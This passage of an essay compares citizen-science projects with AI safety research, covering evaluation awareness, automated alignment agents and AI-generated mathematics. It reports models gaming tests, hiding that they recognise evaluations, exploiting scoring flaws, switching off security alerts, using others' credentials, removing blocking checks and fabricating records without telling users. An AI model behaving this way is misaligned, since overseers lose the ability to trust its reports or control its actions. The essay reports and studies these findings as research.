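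The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also reformulated its problem after the contest. Later in 2022 it released a paper on "the presumption of independence", which it called central to its approach to ELK. For example, a third of whole numbers are divisible by 3 and a fifth by 5, so without further information one would guess that a fifteenth are divisible by both. ARC wanted general rules for making such guesses and for revising them when somebody points out a connection. It hoped to use them to explain a model's usual behaviour, and so to notice when the diamond appears on the screen for an unusual reason.

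People can test a proposed rule on mathematical examples whose answers they already know, which is easier than judging a strategy for training honest reporters. But a solution might not help with ELK, and the work still requires a strong background in mathematics.

In both cases, a few people who knew the problem well reformulated it. The same was true of Polymath8, where participants could divide the work only after they had understood Zhang's proof, and of the Equational Theories Project, where Tao chose the question to suit the method. An organiser who wants volunteers to work on a hard alignment problem may therefore have to pay for months of expert work before there are any tasks to give them.

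## What is left for volunteers when AI systems can do the tasks?

Dividing a problem into small, separate tasks whose answers take little work to check also makes the problem easier to automate. An organiser can describe each task to an AI system in a single message. If a program can check the answers, the system can make hundreds of attempts and submit only those that pass, and its developers can use the same check to train the next version. Red-teamers already compete with automated attackers, and curl's maintainers read bug reports that language models wrote.

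### How Galaxy Zoo shares the work with a neural network

Galaxy Zoo originally collected an average of 38 votes per image. A later round covered 314,000 galaxies from the DECaLS survey, and Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues estimated in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) that collecting 40 votes for each would have taken about eight years. From June 2019, the team therefore asked for 40 votes only on the galaxies that would be most useful for training a neural network, and at least five on the others.

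To find the most informative galaxies, a program randomly switched off parts of the network many times, creating slightly different versions of it. Each version predicted what share of volunteers would say that a galaxy had features, such as spiral arms, instead of being smooth. Suppose half the versions predict 90% and the other half 10%. They can't all be right, so the volunteers' votes will correct some of them. If every version predicts 50%, collecting 40 votes would probably just confirm that the galaxy is ambiguous.

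The program scored each galaxy by subtracting the average uncertainty of the separate versions from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. In the simplest case, a single vote, we can measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The combined prediction is 50% for both galaxies, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. A version that predicts 90% or 10% has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the first galaxy scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The second scores 1 − 1 = 0.

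173,870 galaxies received only about five votes each, which saved roughly six million classifications. The networks predicted how volunteers would have answered every question about every galaxy. Their predictions were about as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. The paper also reports 99% accuracy, but only for galaxies on which volunteers largely agreed. Both figures measure agreement with the volunteers' answers, so a network could score well while copying a bias the volunteers share, such as mistaking blurred spirals for ellipticals.

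A more recent round used images of a region that the Euclid space telescope is also studying. Pearson and colleagues report that a network called Zoobot was first trained on the fully classified third of the 47,347 images, then helped choose which of the rest most needed people to classify them. The round also yielded 51 new gravitational lenses. Pearson and colleagues note that such networks often perform poorly on lenses, mergers and irregular galaxies, which are rare or complex, so people can still do useful work on them.

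The loss of chance discoveries is harder to measure. If each viewer has a 2% chance of asking about a strange object, five viewers give it only about a 10% chance of being noticed. Future surveys will photograph billions of galaxies, and people may never look at most of the images. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) describes one response, in which a program picks out unusual images and volunteers decide which are interesting. This should help with many oddities, but nobody will see those the program does not flag.

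### Foldit after AlphaFold

AlphaFold can now predict most protein structures much more accurately than Foldit players could, so Foldit's organisers have moved players to other tasks. In some puzzles, players use the original laboratory data to rebuild published structures that seem to contain mistakes. In others, they design new proteins or small drug-like molecules.

The organisers also added AlphaFold to the game. A player who has designed a protein can use AlphaFold to predict the chain's shape and see whether it matches the design. This gives players a check besides Rosetta's score, although they could learn to exploit AlphaFold's errors too.

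Volunteers may not have a role in protein design for much longer. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory published RFdiffusion, a program that generates new protein designs. Foldit has survived by changing its tasks, which requires organisers who know the field well enough to keep finding new ones.

### Polymath projects with AI participants

In April 2026, the mathematician Gil Kalai and two colleagues proposed a pilot Polymath discussion in which they would post a problem on a blog and let AI agents comment (Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer, 2026, *Polymath Plus AI*). They use a standard prompt to ask each agent for three or four paragraphs containing, for example, a new idea, a counterexample or a reply to somebody else. Gowers asked people for much the same thing in 2009.

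The similarly named Polymath Plus would also use AI to manage the discussion and verify proofs. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, the project's team includes two Polymath1 participants, Gowers and Jason Dyer. Automatic summaries might help people who can't keep up with fifty comments a day, but AI agents could also post far more comments than that. Both proposals are still plans, so they don't yet show whether a group of people and AI systems would do better than either alone.

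### Who will read 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

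About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which left about 216 for people to check by reading. If each took an expert two weeks, one person would need more than eight years to check them all. The people best able to do this also have their own research, and they may have little to publish if they find no mistakes.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, who had searched for narrow patterns in Polymath8, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

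Many of the manuscripts were also hard to read. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Curl's maintainers also had to read many poor submissions, and by 2025 fewer than 5% of the reports they received described real flaws. Many of OpenAI's results, however, may be correct and important, so mathematicians can't safely ignore them.

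Later that month, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Three experts agreed to examine the result, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. One of the three said they would not be paid, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. They are volunteers by the definition used here, though very few people could take their place. In an open letter, they asked how the field should credit people who check and explain AI results.

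An independent advisory group, AGMAI, had recommended a day earlier that companies not choose who sees results first. It warned that letting companies choose leads to unequal access and allows them to borrow the reputations of the experts they pick.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment problems too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods, and outperformed human researchers.

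In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then gave agents ten common failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It proposed a training method and data, looked at the trained model's scores on several safety tests and tried to improve them without making the model less capable.

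According to Anthropic, the agents found a successful method for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to raise particular scores. Laboratory experiments provided a similar check on Foldit's designs.

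Anthropic also compared the agents with human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, while the humans closed 20%. The agents tested their ideas repeatedly, so the difference may be partly due to how many chances each side had to improve its ideas.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where researchers can't easily measure success. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). So far, the agents have succeeded on the kind of problem that would also suit volunteers. The published results come from Anthropic's own researchers and fellows, so an independent replication would be useful. The code is public, and volunteers with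 enough computing power could do this.

### Work that people might keep

People might continue to choose the questions. Researchers chose the ten failures for Anthropic's agents, and Tao chose the subject of the Equational Theories Project. But several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions it answered, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. Choosing questions also occupies very few people. Tao's choice gave work to more than fifty contributors, but he would be the only person the project needed if AI systems could do their work.

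Writing formal proofs no longer looks like lasting work for volunteers. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalise for years. By November the company said it could do this in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

People still have to check that a formal proof proves the right theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. But the paper presents a different argument from the one Lean checked.

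Sometimes this check is quick. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of a major result about the Riemann zeta function is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A few experts could read many such statements, so the work, though important, may not need a crowd. AI systems may also become good at it.

More people could work on noticing odd behavior in models, because an automated researcher with a list of known failures won't necessarily look for new ones. Each discovery creates work for people only briefly, because researchers can then write programs to find similar cases, as they did with glitch tokens. But new models keep showing new oddities, and hundreds of millions of users have a chance to notice them.

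The case for volunteers is strongest in independent scrutiny, because a company has an interest in believing its own results. However good the company's AI checker is, outsiders have reason to want one that the company does not control. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising a famous theorem, and volunteers could use similar AI tools to check a company's claims.

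However, outsiders can only scrutinize what they have access to. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. It later claimed a major result in physics but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Sutherland also wanted the company to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without these, outsiders can't easily learn when the model fails.

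### What volunteers think

Zooniverse, the website that hosts Galaxy Zoo and many other projects, recorded its billionth classification in June 2026. About a third of its active projects use machine learning. Some volunteers now correct the output of a program trained on their earlier work. For example, volunteers on Civil War Bluejackets used to transcribe historical records but now correct automatic transcriptions.

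Volunteers had raised concerns about AI, so Zooniverse consulted them while drawing up rules. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) describes four workshops, each preceded by a survey that drew between 635 and more than 1,400 responses. Opinions ranged from excitement to outright mistrust, and the main worry was that AI would make the data worse. The respondents chose to answer, so they may not represent Zooniverse's three million volunteers.

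Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* asks research teams to explain which methods they use, when and why, so that people can decide whether to take part. Telling volunteers only that their answers will train a model is not enough. Volunteers may not use tools such as ChatGPT to classify images unless a project allows it.

Volunteers' consent is harder to protect after a project ends. Zooniverse normally requires teams to publish their data about two years after launch, and AI companies can then use the data for purposes the volunteers never agreed to. Zooniverse considered changing this policy but kept it, partly because most survey respondents preferred open data to closed data.

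Some mathematicians fear that they helped to produce OpenAI's results by using its tools. Tristan Buckmaster has accused OpenAI of using his ideas, which the company denies. He suggested that such fears could make researchers less willing to discuss their work publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. That reluctance would be especially damaging to Polymath projects, which depend on people posting half-formed ideas.

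AI need not drive volunteers away. Fortson and colleagues cite a study in which Galaxy Zoo volunteers, given the choice, strongly preferred to work alongside machines. AI's effect on volunteers' learning varies. In Gravity Spy, which studies signals from gravitational-wave detectors, a program gives volunteers harder tasks as they improve. But novice birdwatchers who used an AI assistant to identify birds learned less about them.

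Zooniverse also warns research teams against giving all the easy tasks to machines, because the remaining work may be too hard for newcomers. The volunteers who studied the Green Peas had started by classifying ordinary galaxies. Newcomers to AI safety often start by replicating a result or fixing an evaluation. Organisers who give those jobs to agents may save time now but have fewer people later who can check the agents' work.

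## Where does the comparison with AI safety fail?

Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI model is safe, which limits the comparison with projects that classify galaxies or prove theorems. A galaxy has the same shape whatever people call it, and a proof assistant either accepts or rejects a finished proof.

### Nothing settled to check against

Nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company therefore relies on three kinds of indirect evidence: fixed tests for known failures, records of how models behave in training and real use, and AI agents that search for new failures.

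People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. One researcher might call that dangerous and another might call it a misunderstanding, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

AI companies do much of the testing themselves, each with its own framework. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations, such as a long conversation in which the user gradually changes the subject. Volunteers could write thousands of careful single questions and still miss how a model behaves in those situations.

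People agree more easily on narrower claims, such as whether an agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone. Galaxy Zoo also kept its questions simple. Volunteers can supply many such answers, which can show that one model follows instructions better than another. But somebody still has to decide which failures matter and how many are acceptable before calling a model safe. Galaxy Zoo's astronomers never had to make such a decision to publish their catalogue.

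### Models can recognise a test

An AI model may react to being tested if it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The galaxies in Galaxy Zoo could not react to being studied, although the volunteers classified them more carefully while the mirrored images were on the site.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The researchers had chosen questions that worked well on that model. A record's score was the share of the model's answers that indicated a test.

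The researchers summarised the results using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) did better than its predecessors.

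These figures show what models can do when asked, but models often don't mention that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model had identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. Researchers who read only what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

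Chinese models have developed the same ability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Neo Research, the company behind this finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

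It is harder to say how awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness, which is consistent with models behaving better when they know someone is watching. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern in six models at OpenAI. All six did worse in a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

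The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning itself as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised their success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

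A newer model may behave differently when told that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

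Researchers have several partial remedies. Space Warps mixed test images with real ones so that volunteers could not tell them apart. OpenAI similarly takes real conversations, removes personal details and has a new model continue them. However, if the model being tested uses tools, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

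Volunteers can help by supplying records of real use. Li and colleagues took most of their real agent sessions from logs people had published of their own work with coding agents. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also adjust its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users.

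OpenAI found that models which did better in its test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank them, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. No one has shown that models answer honestly when researchers ask whether something is a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

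### The best models are closed

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers could look up the same survey data as the professionals, but developers of the most capable AI models keep the weights private, and outsiders can't use some of these models at all. For example, OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came mostly from an unreleased model.

Even employees may not have much freedom. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some people at AI companies say they have little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers therefore avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish.

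Open-weight models, whose weights are public, are the obvious substitute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into an index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months is a short delay for a volunteer who wants to study how models work, though the true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026. A volunteer with an ordinary gaming computer is further behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small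 enough to run on one took up to a year to match the frontier.

Open-weight models are good for questions about mechanisms, such as why a token goes untrained or whether a probe detects lies or merely long sentences. They can't answer several others:

- How does a particular closed model behave? In Gray Swan's tests, reported by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. If two closed models differ this much, an open-weight model is a poor guide to either.
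- What new abilities or faults have appeared at the frontier? By the time an open-weight model has them, people may have been using the closed one for months.
- What happened during training, and how do companies use their models internally? Only the developer has those records.

### Some findings are dangerous to publish

The Polymath participants posted every idea as soon as they had it, which did no harm because nobody can misuse a bound on the gap between primes. If AI safety volunteers posted a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons in the same way, someone could misuse it.

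Security researchers handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, and the two agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days later. The developer fixes the flaw and sends the fix to users. The finder then publishes the details, so others can learn from them and the finder gets credit. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the flaw secret and never fix it.

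This is already awkward for open-source software, because a fix appears in the public code before most users have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

An attack that works on one company's AI model often works on others, so the finder may have to negotiate with several developers at once. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't make them install a fix.

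Secrecy makes a volunteer project much less productive. Participants can't build on half-formed ideas they aren't allowed to see, and they may duplicate one another's work, as entrants in the ELK contest did. The organisers also have to decide whom to trust, which is hard, as the xz backdoor showed. A student who needs something to show an employer may have to wait months before mentioning the project's best result.

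Most findings in AI safety, however, are harmless to publish. A faulty scoring rule or a list of glitch tokens is unlikely to help anyone do harm. A project can discuss its methods and totals openly and keep the dangerous examples private, much as Gray Swan did with most of its contestants' attacks, but outsiders then can't check what the organisers withhold. Findings are also hard to sort in advance, because a group discussing an idea in public may learn that it is dangerous only after several people have helped to develop it.

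### One rare failure

If volunteers mislabel 1% of the galaxies in a catalogue of 900,000, then 9,000 labels are wrong, but an astronomer's estimate of the share that are spirals will be off by at most one percentage point. In AI safety, a single missed fault could cause a catastrophe, and catching faults in other models would not reduce the harm. If 50 models each have one such fault and a safety review has a 1% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

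Additional reviews help if they miss different things. If two independent reviews each miss 1% of faults, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. But if reviewers share a bias, so that half of the faults each one misses are of a kind none of them thinks to look for, the combined miss rate will never fall below 0.5%, however many people take part.

A failure may also be too rare to show up in a test. A model that does something disastrous in one task out of a million has about a 1% chance of doing it during a test of 10,000 tasks. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

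OpenAI therefore uses its auditing agents to look for failures that ordinary use might not reveal for a long time. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user.

Foldit needed only one good shape, and the Busy Beaver volunteers had to settle every machine, so neither project relied on averages. The Busy Beaver volunteers could settle every machine because they had a complete list of cases and an exact definition of the answer, and AI safety has neither. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a check of every case, because another group may still succeed, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

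Developers can also make a missed fault less harmful. An agent without permission to delete backups can't destroy them, whatever is wrong with it. Volunteers could test such limits one by one, which is easier than finding every fault in the model.

### Models that change within months

AI models go out of date much faster than the subjects of earlier volunteer projects. The galaxies in the Sloan survey will look the same in a thousand years, and the fifth value in the Busy Beaver problem took more than six decades to find. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. An AI Safety Camp team that began studying Opus 4.5 in January would have been two versions behind by the end of April.

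Publication adds to the delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Tests can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may find a test environment realistic while the next easily recognises it as artificial.

Li and colleagues' work shows which parts of a project remain useful. They built on a set of 1,000 records that Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025. They kept the basic method, four of the five questions and some of the real conversations. They replaced the old test records with new ones that each model generates for itself, and stopped using the same questions for every model because questions chosen for one could work badly on another. Their software accepts any test written for Inspect, so other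 people can replace the parts that go out of date.

The same distinction applies to other volunteer work, though the lifetimes below are rough judgements:

| Output | How long it stays useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one model | Months | A new version replaces the model |
| Jailbreak | Until the developer blocks it | It may still be useful for testing later models |
| Fixed set of test questions | One or two generations | Later models answer them all or recognise the test |
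| Testing software | As long as someone maintains it | It can run new tests on new models |
| Explanation of a fault | As long as developers build models in the same way | Glitch tokens were still appearing in 2026 |
| Proof or statistical method | Indefinitely | It does not depend on any model |

A method can remain useful after the finding it produced no longer holds. peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 appeared to be an exception. The author discovered this by reusing a line from the earlier experiment, and anyone can add the same line to a test of the next model.
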